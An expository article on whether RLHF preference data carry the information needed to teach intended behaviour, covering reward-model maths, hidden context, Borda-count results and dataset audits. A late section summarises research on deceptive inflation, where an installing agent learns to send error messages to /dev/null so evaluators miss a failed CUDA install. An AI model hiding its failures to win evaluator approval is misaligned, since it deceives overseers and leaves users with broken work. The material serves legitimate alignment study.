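# Checking whether RLHF training data holds enough information to teach the intended behaviour

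## What the annotator, the reward model and the policy each see

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences as a numerical score, and further training adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which gave the method its usual form. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still treats that project's approach as the canonical recipe. The method suits aims that nobody can write down as a formula, such as tact or clarity, because telling a better answer from a worse one is much easier than writing a perfect one.

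The policy is the language model being trained, and the reward model is the model that scores answers. The annotator, a person or a language model standing in for one, compares two answers to a prompt. The prompt, the two answers and the annotator's label make up a preference pair. Context is everything beyond the bare request that affects which answer is better, such as earlier turns of the conversation or the profession of the person asking. The policy and the reward model learn only from a record of the annotator's choices, which can leave out something on which a choice depended.

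### One pair, from prompt to policy update

Liu, Shi and Sun's survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026; not Lambert's book of the same title), includes a real pair of answers from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check a recent source because office-holders change. The user preferred GPT-4's answer. Zuma left office in February 2018, so the right label depends on the date of the conversation, which is not in the query.

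The InstructGPT pipeline collected pairs like this after a first round of supervised training, in which the model imitated answers that hired labelers had written to about 13,000 prompts. Labelers then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. To build the reward model, the engineers took a language model, removed the layer that predicts the next word and trained the rest to take a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and output a single number, the score *r*(*x*, *y*).

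The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B, given *x*) = σ(*r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Suppose the reward model currently gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.2 and the Zuma answer 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 in 100 annotators would prefer the Ramaphosa answer. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the recorded choice. The annotator picked the Ramaphosa answer, so the loss is 0.31, and the update slightly widens the gap between the scores. If the annotator had picked the Zuma answer, the loss would have been 1.31, and the update would have narrowed the gap, with a gradient nearly three times as large.

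As Liu and colleagues point out, only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to both scores leaves every prediction unchanged. If many annotators compare the same two answers to the same prompt, the best-fitting difference is the natural logarithm of the odds of their votes. A split of 73 to 27 gives a difference of about 1, and an even split gives 0. The formula has only one score for each prompt and answer, so the score can't vary with who is asking.

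In the last stage the policy writes fresh answers to sampled prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, classically proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more probable. Most teams subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model, so that the training target becomes

average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − τ × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved and τ sets the price of moving them. Take a starting model that gives either president with equal probability, and set τ to 0.5. The optimum then has odds of e^(1/0.5), about 7.4 to 1, in favour of Ramaphosa. A preference that 73 per cent of annotators share has become an answer that the policy gives 88 per cent of the time, and a smaller τ would push the figure higher. No annotator reads the new answers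 at this point. Some teams skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which updates the policy on the pairs themselves, but an omission in the record reaches the policy by that route too.

### Who sees what

The table below shows the standard arrangement, in which the reward model receives only a prompt and an answer. Several entries are conditional because they depend on what a team's software showed annotators and what it saved.

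| Information | User, when asking | Annotator, when labelling | Reward model, in training and scoring | Policy, when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation) | Often not | Only if the labelling screen shows it | Only if the saved prompt includes it | Yes in use; in training, only if the prompt includes it |
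| Earlier turns | Yes | Yes, if the screen shows the whole conversation | Yes, if the saved prompt includes them | Yes |
| Attachments | Yes | Only if the annotator can open them | Only in a form the model can process | Only in a form the model can process |
| Tool results (search pages, program output) | Often a summary at most | Only if someone logged and displayed them | Only if the saved transcript includes them | Yes, when the tool has run before the answer |
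| Labelling guidelines | No | Yes | Usually no, except through their effect on labels | Usually no |
| Annotator's identity | No | Yes | Usually no | No |
| User's situation and purpose | Yes | Only what the conversation reveals | Only what the saved prompt reveals | What the prompt reveals, plus what the policy can find out by asking |

InstructGPT's documentation describes the gap between the first two columns. The labelers had not written the prompts, so a labeler's reading of a prompt could differ from what its author wanted. OpenAI asked labelers to infer the intent as best they could and to skip inputs where the task was very unclear. It also tried having them mark outputs as "potentially harmful", but stopped because the judgement required too much speculation about how someone would use the text, which nothing on the labeler's screen showed.

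Information is lost between the annotator and the reward model because of how a team saves its data. For conversations, Lambert describes a common practice of storing all the previous turns as a single prompt, which keeps them available. He also shows how easily the reason for a preference can be lost. To teach a model to follow precise instructions, a team can ask for a goldfish poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g, ask again without that condition, and label the first poem as better. The saved prompt has to include the condition, because otherwise the reward model would receive two goldfish poems and a preference for one of them, without the instruction that explains it.

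Some teams have given the reward model more information. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a single reward model that receives a different system prompt for each kind of preference, so that conflicting standards from different domains do not interfere with each other. This prompt instructs the reward model and is separate from the system prompt that governs a user's conversation. *PIRA* (2025) puts general evaluation instructions into the reward model's input, which changes part of the guidelines row from "no" to "yes".

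### Three tests of sufficiency

A pair can lose information at three points, and a team can check each one separately.

- **Annotator test:** could a competent annotator, following the guidelines, tell from what was on the screen which answer was the intended one?
- **Reward-model test:** do the reward model's inputs contain whatever the label depended on?
- **Policy test:** does the policy have what the reward depended on, or can it obtain it?

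Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a failure of the annotator test in robotics. Annotators watched flat video of a robot hand that was meant to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which could look like a grasp on a flat image. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses the general case mathematically. If training proceeds as though the evaluators had seen everything, the policy can learn to make results look better than they are, or to spend effort impressing the evaluators. Even when the designers know exactly what the evaluators could not see, the feedback may still fit several different goals.

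A medical question shows how the tests can give different results. Someone asks for the maximum daily dose of colchicine, a gout drug, for a person with severe kidney disease. Answer A gives dose reductions by level of kidney function, in clinical vocabulary. Answer B explains in plain words that the drug can build up in the body, lists warning signs and tells the reader not to change the dose without the prescriber. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project on training medical models from physicians' judgements, recommends that answers to laypeople put plain language and clear actions first, while answers to professionals may be technical so long as they stay safe. The better answer is therefore A if a doctor is asking and B if it is the patient's son.

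Suppose first that the labelling screen shows a profile identifying the asker as a hospital doctor, and the annotator picks A. The saved dataset keeps the question and the answers but not the profile. This pair passes the annotator test but fails the reward-model test. When the patient's son sends the same question and the annotator picks B, the reward model receives identical inputs with opposite labels.

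If the profile is also missing from the annotator's screen, every annotator assumes the asker is a member of the public and picks B, even though she is a doctor. The reward model can predict these labels perfectly from the text, so the pair passes the reward-model test, but it fails the annotator test because no annotator could have known which answer served this asker. A written guideline to assume a layperson unless the conversation indicates otherwise can fix this, because it makes B, the plain version, the intended answer even for a doctor who does not mention her profession. The rule does not need to be in the reward model's input, because it never varies and can be learned from the labels alone.

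In a third arrangement, the team adds the profile to the reward model's input but trains the policy on the bare question. The annotator and reward model pass their tests, but the policy earns a high score for A on some occasions and for B on others, and can't tell from the question which to give. Whether it fails the policy test depends on what it can do about the missing information. Lyu and colleagues sort medical questions into those with sufficient information, those with "reducible" uncertainty, which a follow-up question can settle, and those with "irreducible" uncertainty, which needs an examination or a laboratory test. Uncertainty about the asker's profession is reducible, while uncertainty about kidney function that nobody has measured is irreducible. In the irreducible case, the policy passes only if the reward favours an answer that states its limits and recommends the test.

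Whether the policy can get clarification from the user also depends on the training set-up. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning ended each episode after one response, so the reward model scored any clarifying question without a reply from the user.

### Missing information, label error and model weakness

A reward model can rank answers wrongly because the records are incomplete, because annotators made mistakes, or because the model is too weak to use the information in the records. These causes have different remedies, so it matters which one is responsible.

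Careless mistakes by annotators and information missing from the dataset can produce the same votes. Suppose that 70 per cent of the people who send the colchicine question are laypeople and 30 per cent are doctors, and that annotators see each asker's profile and always choose correctly, but the dataset omits the profile. Then 70 per cent of the votes go to B, and the reward model fits a difference of 0.85 in B's favour. The votes and the fitted difference would be the same if every asker were a layperson and the annotators chose wrongly through carelessness 30 per cent of the time. In that second case the ranking is right for everyone, and careful relabelling would increase the fitted difference. When the profile is missing, the ranking is wrong for every doctor, and a million more pairs of the same kind would not correct it. A result on hidden context, which is information that affected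 the label but is not among the reward model's inputs, gives the general rule for such mixtures.

The usual mathematical description of RLHF obscures this. Casper and colleagues describe a label as a function of the human, the example and random noise. They object that current techniques treat differences between evaluators as noise when they may be real disagreement, so the majority's preference prevails. Agreement rates don't show why labelers disagree either. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed 72.6 per cent of the time, and the disagreements could come from carelessness, differing tastes or prompts that supported two readings.

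Lyu and colleagues had three physicians each relabel 7,034 medical pairs that ordinary users had already labelled. All three physicians agreed on 55.2 per cent of pairs and split two to one on the rest, so any two of them agreed about 70 per cent of the time on average. Physicians matched the original users' labels only 60 to 64 per cent of the time. Lyu and colleagues attribute this gap to a systematic difference between clinical and lay preferences, which would mean that the labels depended partly on who the annotator was. But the gap is only about 6 to 10 percentage points, while two physicians disagreed with each other on about 30 per cent of pairs.

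Model weakness is easier to isolate, because an experimenter can hold the inputs fixed and change the model. Lyu and colleagues did this when choosing an automatic grader. They had Qwen3 models with 4, 14, 32 and 235 billion parameters make the same 11,446 judgements of whether an answer met a written criterion. The models agreed with a GPT-4.1 reference 76.4, 80.2, 87.6 and 87.9 per cent of the time, respectively. Every model received the same text, so missing information cannot explain the eleven-point gap between the 4-billion and 32-billion versions. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) documents another symptom, reward models whose preference flips when someone rewords the text without changing its meaning. Casper and colleagues note that a reward model can learn the wrong features even when every training label is correct.

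An annotator may not be able to use all the information on the screen. For example, two minutes is too little time to read a forty-page attachment. Casper and colleagues count such limits on time and attention as partial observability in effect.

### Written criteria and automatic tests as rewards

Training pipelines in 2025 and 2026 use more than pairwise labels. Lambert lists reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the newest stage of training. In this stage, a program checks a mathematical answer or runs code. Other teams use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a language model uses to grade each answer. Lyu and colleagues trained a small model this way. Its score on the hard portion of HealthBench, a medical benchmark, rose from 5.2 to 21.2 per cent with machine-drafted rubrics, and to 22.9 per cent with rubrics that physicians had corrected.

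The three tests also apply with the author of the criteria in place of the annotator and the grader in place of the reward model. For the larger question set in that project, GPT-5.1 decided from the question alone whether the asker was a professional and then wrote criteria to match, so if a question gives no hint of profession, its rubric is based on a guess. When an automatic code test calls a function by a name the prompt never mentions, the author's judgement was sound and the grader has enough information, but the policy can pass only by luck.

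## Theory: what is learned when the reasons for a label are missing

When doctors and members of the public ask the same question about colchicine and the dataset omits who asked, the reward model learns one score per answer from two conflicting sets of choices. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out how such choices combine. In their model, each answer *a* has a utility *u*(*a*, *z*), which measures how good the answer is and depends partly on *z*, the hidden context that the reward model never receives.

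They describe four sources of hidden context. Annotators may know something that the saved record omits, such as the date. A team may combine labels that annotators gave under different instructions, some for helpfulness and some for harmlessness. Annotators may have different preferences, in which case *z* is the annotator's identity. People also make mistakes, which fit the same mathematics if *z* is random noise in their judgement. Because the definition includes mistakes, a method that detects hidden context also reacts to careless labelling.

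### Why the learned ranking is a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons between random pairs of answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score at all. Under these conditions they prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives:

BC(*a*) = (1/*n*) × Σ P(*a* preferred to *b*), summed over all *n* answers *b*

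The probability P averages over the hidden context, and an answer compared with itself counts as half a win. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who described an equivalent voting rule in the eighteenth century.

In the proof, the loss raises an answer's score if the model predicts fewer wins than the answer actually has, and lowers it if the model predicts more. Training settles when each answer's predicted wins, added up over all its rivals, equal its actual wins. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so an answer with more actual wins must end up with a higher score. The proof also covers a small penalty on large scores, which doesn't change the order.

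The score therefore depends on how often an answer wins. It does not depend on how much each win matters to the person choosing, at least when people always pick the answer they value more.

### A student-aid example with numbers

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather see something else. Their example includes no utilities, so the figures below are made up to show the calculation.

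| Content | Value to high-income users (80%) | Value to low-income users (20%) | Average utility | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other content | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 80% |
| Aid information | 0.9 | 10 | 2.72 | 20% |

Aid information has more than three times the average utility but loses 80 per cent of the comparisons, so the fitted score gap is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, about 1.39, in favour of the other content. With the same penalty setting of 0.5 as in the example of the two presidents, training would move a policy from even odds to 16 to 1 against showing the aid information.

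Recording the user's income in the saved prompt resolves the conflict. The reward model can then learn that high-income users prefer the other content and low-income users prefer the aid information, and a policy that also has the user's income can serve both groups. But the comparisons still don't include utilities. A low-income user picks the aid information whether it is worth 10 or 0.1, so the comparisons don't show which content has the higher expected utility for a user whose income is unknown, and the policy would have to ask.

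*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) shows that comparisons can fail to determine which policy someone prefers, even without a mixed population. Two people can agree on the better answer to every prompt and still disagree about which prompts matter most. Their comparisons would be identical, but if one policy does well on medical questions and another on recipes, the two people could prefer different policies. The paper proposes also collecting how strongly people prefer the better answer, for example by asking how much they would pay to get it.

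Random error alone could produce the same 80/20 split, as with the colchicine votes. If every user valued the other content 1.39 more than the aid information and chose with the random error described by the Bradley-Terry formula, the other content would win 80 per cent of the comparisons. It would also be the right choice for everyone, including the users who voted against it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from such data. In their proof, answer A has a utility of 0 for everyone. In one population, answer B has a utility of 3 for half the people and −1 for the rest, for an average of 1. In another, B has a utility of 1 for half the people and −3 for the rest, for an average of −1. Half of each population prefers A and half prefers B, so an algorithm must return the same ranking for both populations and will be wrong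 about at least one.

### When the ranking comes out right

Hidden context is often harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned order matches average utility when the hidden context changes every answer's utility independently and in the same way, for example by adding the same kind of bell-shaped noise. Ordinary lapses of attention may come close to meeting this condition. The student-aid example is far from meeting it, because income changes the value of the aid information by 9.1 points and the value of the other content by only 1.

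*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) applies the Borda theorem to pairs on which every hidden context favours the same option. Anyone who prefers the worse option to some third option must also prefer the better option to that third one, so the better option has the higher Borda count. A reward model trained on mixed labels can therefore learn a standard that all annotators share, even if they disagree about everything else.

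A reward model can also fail when the majority prefers the answer with the highest average utility. In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60 per cent of people value answer A at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90 per cent value B at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values C at 2. A has the highest average utility, at 6 against 2.8 for B and 2 for C, and beats each of the others with 60 per cent of the votes. But B beats C with 90 per cent, which raises B's Borda count to 0.60, above A's 0.57, so the reward model ranks B first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) connects this to a long-known weakness of Borda's rule, which can fail to choose a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other one head to head.

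It is debatable whether a team should want average utility instead. The Borda count gives less weight to extreme preferences, which is bad for the students who need the grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues concede that serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Another drawback of the Borda count is harder to defend, because annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. Someone who wants A to win can rank its closest rival below answers they like less.

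The theorem's assumption of random pairs also matters in practice, because teams choose which answers to compare. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) restates the result for any sampling scheme, with each answer's win rate measured against the alternatives the team sampled. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three answers and two equally common types of user. Raising the third answer's share of the samples from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the order of the first two, even with unlimited data.

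They also looked for the effect in 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys, after estimating how much respondents valued each option. Changing the mix of alternatives altered the Borda ranking in 306 questions and the top choice in 136. In half of the 306, shifting less than 23 per cent of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking. These figures depend on the estimated values, and survey options differ greatly from chatbot answers, but a team might shift the mix at least as much by switching the model that generates its answers.

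### Detecting hidden context with distributional preference learning

A team that can't record the missing context may still be able to detect it. In distributional preference learning (DPL), the reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. In the mean-and-variance version, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation *s* for each answer, and predicts

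P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(*s*_A² + *s*_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training uses the same kind of loss as for an ordinary reward model. A categorical version spreads probability over a set of evenly spaced scores, ten in the experiments.

An answer's results against many rivals provide the information about *s*. Its *s* is small if it reliably beats weak rivals and loses to strong ones, and large if it sometimes beats strong rivals and sometimes loses to weak ones. A single pair can't determine *s*. The 80/20 split in the student-aid example only requires the fraction inside Φ to be 0.84, so a gap of 0.84 with a combined spread of 1 fits as well as a gap of 8.4 with a combined spread of 10.

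Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested distributional preference learning (DPL) on artificial data, where the alternatives were numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an alternative's utility was the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden coin flip made the utility either twice the number or zero, so the average still equalled the number. Ordinary preference learning nonetheless scored these alternatives well below those just under 0.8. By the Borda formula, 0.79 wins 89 per cent of its comparisons, while 0.9 wins only half. DPL correctly gave the alternatives above 0.8 a large spread in utility.

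To measure hidden context in a whole dataset, they use the explained variance:

*r*² = variance of the means across answers / (variance of the means + average of *s*²)

An *r*² of 1 would mean the recorded inputs explain all the variation in utility. The method attributes the unexplained share, 1 − *r*², to hidden context.

A more realistic test used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators chose the more helpful answer in one part and the less harmful answer in the other. When a reward model is trained on both parts, its inputs don't include the instruction the annotators followed. At first this caused little trouble, because people had written most of the prompts in the harmlessness part to provoke bad behaviour, so the reward models could recognise those prompts and apply the matching standard. An unrecorded instruction is harmful hidden context only when it can't be inferred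 from the inputs.

The researchers therefore made the problem harder by having GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite instruction. Given the same instruction as the original annotators, GPT-3.5 agreed with their labels 63 per cent of the time. The researchers trained reward models from Llama-2-7B, a small open model. With the mean-and-variance version, *r*² was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the mixture. The corresponding values for the categorical version were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

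In both versions the mixture had the lowest *r*², which supports using *r*² as a detector. But the absolute values are hard to interpret, because an *r*² of 0.53 came from two mixed objectives in one version and a single objective in the other. A team would therefore need a baseline from the same version on data it trusts. The single-objective models also went through their data twice and the combined model only once, which kept the number of training steps about equal but may have affected the spreads. And either missing context or label error could cause a low *r*².

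The second part of the experiment tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues collected 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one jailbroken, and counted how often each reward model scored the jailbroken one higher. For the DPL models, they also tried a cautious score, using the 1st percentile of the predicted range instead of its mean.

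| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers jailbroken answer | Matches people's helpfulness choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, mean score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, cautious score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL, mean score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
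| Categorical DPL, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

With mean scores, both DPL models did worse than the standard model on jailbreaks. The improvement came from the cautious score, which counts disagreement against an answer. The drop from 25.1 to 13.4 per cent corresponds to 22 of the 187 pairs, while helpfulness accuracy fell by 2 percentage points. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a policy with these scores. Cautious scoring would also penalise answers that divide annotators for reasons unrelated to harm.

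Trained reward models can also depart from the theory. If scores matched the votes on each pair, the two answers in a pair that split annotators evenly would get nearly equal scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, trained reward models from Llama-3-8B on two datasets with several labels per pair. The score gaps were similar whether annotators had agreed or disagreed about a pair, even when the models were trained on every individual label instead of the majority vote. A likely reason is that the theory assumes a separate score for each answer and unlimited votes, whereas a trained model has a few votes per pair and generalises from other examples. Zhang and colleagues' own distributional reward models were better at separating divided pairs from agreed ones, with an AUROC 0.16 higher (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

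### What anonymous comparisons can't recover

The impossibility proof of Siththaranjan and colleagues assumes that people always pick the answer they value more, however small the difference. Real choices are less consistent, and the degree of inconsistency gives information about how much people care. Suppose the users in the student-aid example choose with Bradley-Terry noise. High-income users, for whom the two answers differ in value by only 0.1, now pick the other content 52.5 per cent of the time. Low-income users still pick the aid information almost always. The aid information wins 58 per cent of all comparisons, so the reward model ranks the two correctly.

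Even when users' choices are noisy, a majority's slight preference can outweigh a minority's strong objection. In an example from the appendix of *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, 90 per cent of users value one answer at 1, while the other 10 per cent find it offensive and value it at −10. All of them value the alternative at 0.5. The first answer wins 56 per cent of the comparisons, although its average value is −0.1.

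Shirali and colleagues prove that the problem is general. With two or more answers and two or more types of user, no method can learn from anonymous comparisons how the answers rank by average reward, for any model in which the probability of a choice varies smoothly with the difference in reward. In the student-aid example, suppose every user in one population values the other content 1.39 more than the aid information and picks it 80 per cent of the time. In a second population, nine users in ten value the other content 2.08 more and pick it 89 per cent of the time, while the tenth values the aid information 30 more and practically never picks the other content. Both populations pick the other content 80 per cent of the time overall, but in the second the aid information has the higher average reward, by 1.13.

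Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average utility this can cost. Their measure, distortion, is the best achievable average utility divided by what a method achieves, in the worst possible population. They scale utilities from 0 to 1 and use a parameter β for how consistently people choose. At β = 5, a person who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one 99.3 per cent of the time. If each user supplies only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

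(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. In the worst population, then, users get about 40 per cent of the average utility they could have had.

Standard RLHF can do considerably worse. Its distortion can grow exponentially with β when the policy must stay close to a starting model, and it has no bound in terms of β if the two answers in a pair are not sampled independently. Gölz and colleagues show that an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, has the best possible guarantee for large β. It trains the policy to get at least half the pairwise votes against any rival policy, without first reducing the votes to one score per answer. These are all worst-case results, and a typical population may lose much less.

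Recording which annotator made each choice recovers part of the missing information. In the two populations with the 80 per cent vote, imagined repeat judgements show why. If the same person judged the same pair twice without remembering the first choice, the two choices would conflict 32 per cent of the time when all users are alike, but only 18 per cent of the time in the mixed population, where one person's choices agree more often than those of different people. Shirali and colleagues use this extra consistency to estimate how much rewards vary between users. Their method trains a model of joint choices and needs only pairs of comparisons linked to the same annotator, so nobody has to answer the same question twice.

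A corrected version of DPO, the method that skips the reward model, adds the estimated variance to the training objective. In a small simulation with three types of user, plain DPO favoured a compromise answer, while the corrected version moved towards the answers with the highest average reward. The correction is approximate, and it can't measure very strong preferences well, because a person who would lose 30 units of reward and a person who would lose 300 both make the same choice almost every time.

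A team can recover the ranking of answers by average reward exactly if every type of user labels every pair. When all types agree on a pair, the odds that they chose the first answer rather than the second equal the product of each type's odds. The logarithm of that product is the sum of the types' reward differences, which gives the ranking. However, training then ignores every pair on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and reaches the correct answer must discard those pairs.

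To test this, they relabelled HH-RLHF with simulated users of three types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the true average reward on 89.6 per cent of test pairs, compared with 93.9 per cent for one trained on unanimous labels. For DPO the figures were 67.4 and 71.7 per cent. To get unanimous labels, the simulation redrew the three labels for each pair until they agreed, which a team could not do with real annotators.

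Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores uses all the labels, but requires more computing and storage. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds on low-rank reward modelling, which needs less of both. All annotators share a small set of basic reward functions, and each annotator has a list of weights for combining them. Once the basic functions have been learned, a few comparisons are enough to estimate a new annotator's weights.

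Some methods look for groups without identifiers. *MiCRo* (2025) treats the labels as a mixture of several Bradley-Terry models whose proportions depend on the prompt. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) learns a set of reward functions that represent different trade-offs, without knowing who belongs to which group. Neither method contradicts the impossibility result, which concerns the average reward and makes no assumptions about how groups differ. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that anonymous data might reveal the types under additional assumptions, but the inferred types would be only as reliable as those assumptions.

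### Annotators who see less than the policy

So far the annotator has had information that the reward model lacks. The annotator can also lack information, like the people who judged a robot hand from flat video. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, by Lang, Foote and colleagues, studies an AI agent that installs software by typing commands in a terminal. The agent has access to everything that happens, but the human evaluator reads only a log and uses it to estimate how well a run went.

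In the paper's main example, the agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's programming toolkit. It can add a suffix to the install command to send error messages to /dev/null, which discards them. If the log shows only the drivers, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped after installing them or hid a failed CUDA installation. The table uses values from one of the paper's simulations, in which the evaluator considers both explanations equally likely.

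| What happened | What the log shows | True return | Evaluator's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Drivers and CUDA | 11 | 11 |
| Agent stopped after the drivers | Drivers only | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA failed, error logged | Drivers and an error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Drivers only | −5 | −2 |

Hiding a failure makes the outcome slightly worse, because the user doesn't learn of the problem, but makes it look better to the evaluator. If the installation succeeds half the time, leaving errors visible has an average return of 3.5. Hiding them has an average return of 3.0 but appears to the evaluator to average 4.5, so RLHF selects it. With these values, RLHF would select leaving errors visible only if the evaluator were more than five-sixths sure that a missing message meant a hidden failure.

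Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure by comparing the policy that looks best with the one that is truly best.

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy makes evaluators overestimate its results by more, on average, and looks better to them.
- **Overjustification:** the policy makes evaluators underestimate its results by less, on average, and its true return is lower.

They illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser going through last week's work. This leaves the adviser better informed, but leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

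In their software example, an agent installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a package for numerical computing. By default, the log shows nothing when NumPy installs successfully. A verbose option confirms the success but produces a long log that the user doesn't want. Suppose Python alone is worth 1, both packages are worth 6, a failed attempt brings the total to 0, the long log subtracts 1, and NumPy installs successfully half the time. The default installation is best, with an average return of 3. But if the evaluator sees no mention of NumPy in the log and thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that it was installed, the default installation appears to be worth 0.75, and RLHF selects the verbose one, which is worth 2.5. If the evaluator puts the chance at 90 per cent, RLHF selects not installing NumPy at all, which appears to be worth 5.5 but is actually worth 1.

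Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two failures must occur whenever the log is a fixed function of what happened and RLHF's best policy does not have the highest true return. A policy's apparent return equals its true return plus the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. Compared with a truly best policy, the selected policy has a higher apparent return but a lower true return, so it must have higher overestimation, lower underestimation, or both. Higher overestimation together with a higher apparent return is deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation together with a lower true return is overjustification. The same reasoning applies to DPO.

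In simulations, the trained agents switched behaviour at the predicted levels of suspicion in the CUDA example and in all but four settings of the NumPy example. The evaluators were artificial and followed the model exactly. In the model, an evaluator weighs every possible explanation of a log by its probability, has one fixed standard, and doesn't know what policy produced the log. But real evaluators learn about an agent's habits as they work with it. An ideal evaluator who knew the policy exactly could give correct feedback without reading the log.

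Making the evaluator more suspicious does not reliably solve the problem, however. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully only 10 per cent of the time, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers. Suppose also that the evaluator is 90 per cent sure that a missing message means a hidden failure. Stopping is worth 1, but the evaluator estimates its value at −4.4. RLHF then selects attempting the installation with errors left visible, which is worth −2.5, because the evaluator rates visible failures above a missing message.

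If a team knows what the evaluators saw and believed, it can look for a reward that explains their choices given those beliefs. In four simulated settings, this approach found the truly best policy three times, while ordinary RLHF never did. The exception was the CUDA example with even odds. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's choices don't show how to value the two kinds of success separately. A reward function with a large bonus for suppressing errors during a successful installation would fit the feedback perfectly. One of the three successes had the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck. They also prove that when there is no such ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred returns.

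Later papers apply the idea to other kinds of missing information. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) uses a similar model for evaluators who lack the time or capacity to assess everything an agent did. *RLHS* (2025) deals with consequences that follow the conversation, such as a decision the user makes based on the answer. An evaluator can misjudge these consequences even after reading the whole conversation.

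A follow-up by Lang, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), suggests that during training the reward model should receive only what the evaluator saw. If it receives the full run, it can learn that runs with hidden errors deserve high scores, because evaluators who didn't know about the errors approved of them. If it receives only what the evaluator saw, it may learn the evaluator's actual standards, and could then apply them to the full run when scoring the policy. Applying them this way depends on the reward model generalising correctly to information absent from its training data, which the paper presents as a theoretical possibility.

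## Audits: how often prompts and labels lack needed information

How much the theory matters in practice depends on how often real prompts and labels lack information needed for the judgement. Researchers have estimated this by inspecting samples of existing datasets. Their estimates range from about 2 to 76 per cent, largely because they counted different things.

### Chat queries

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, sampled 3,580 queries from five collections that researchers use to compare language models. Of these, 2,500 came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers. The researchers developed categories by reading queries, then used GPT-4o to categorise the whole sample. A query could fall into more than one category.

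| Label | Meaning | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Lacks essential information | What is the best team in the league? | 18.27% |
| Ambiguous | Has several possible meanings | What is a transformer? | 1.87% |
| Subjective | Depends on opinions or values | Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century? | 18.69% |
| Open-ended | Allows many detailed answers | Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs? | 76.17% |
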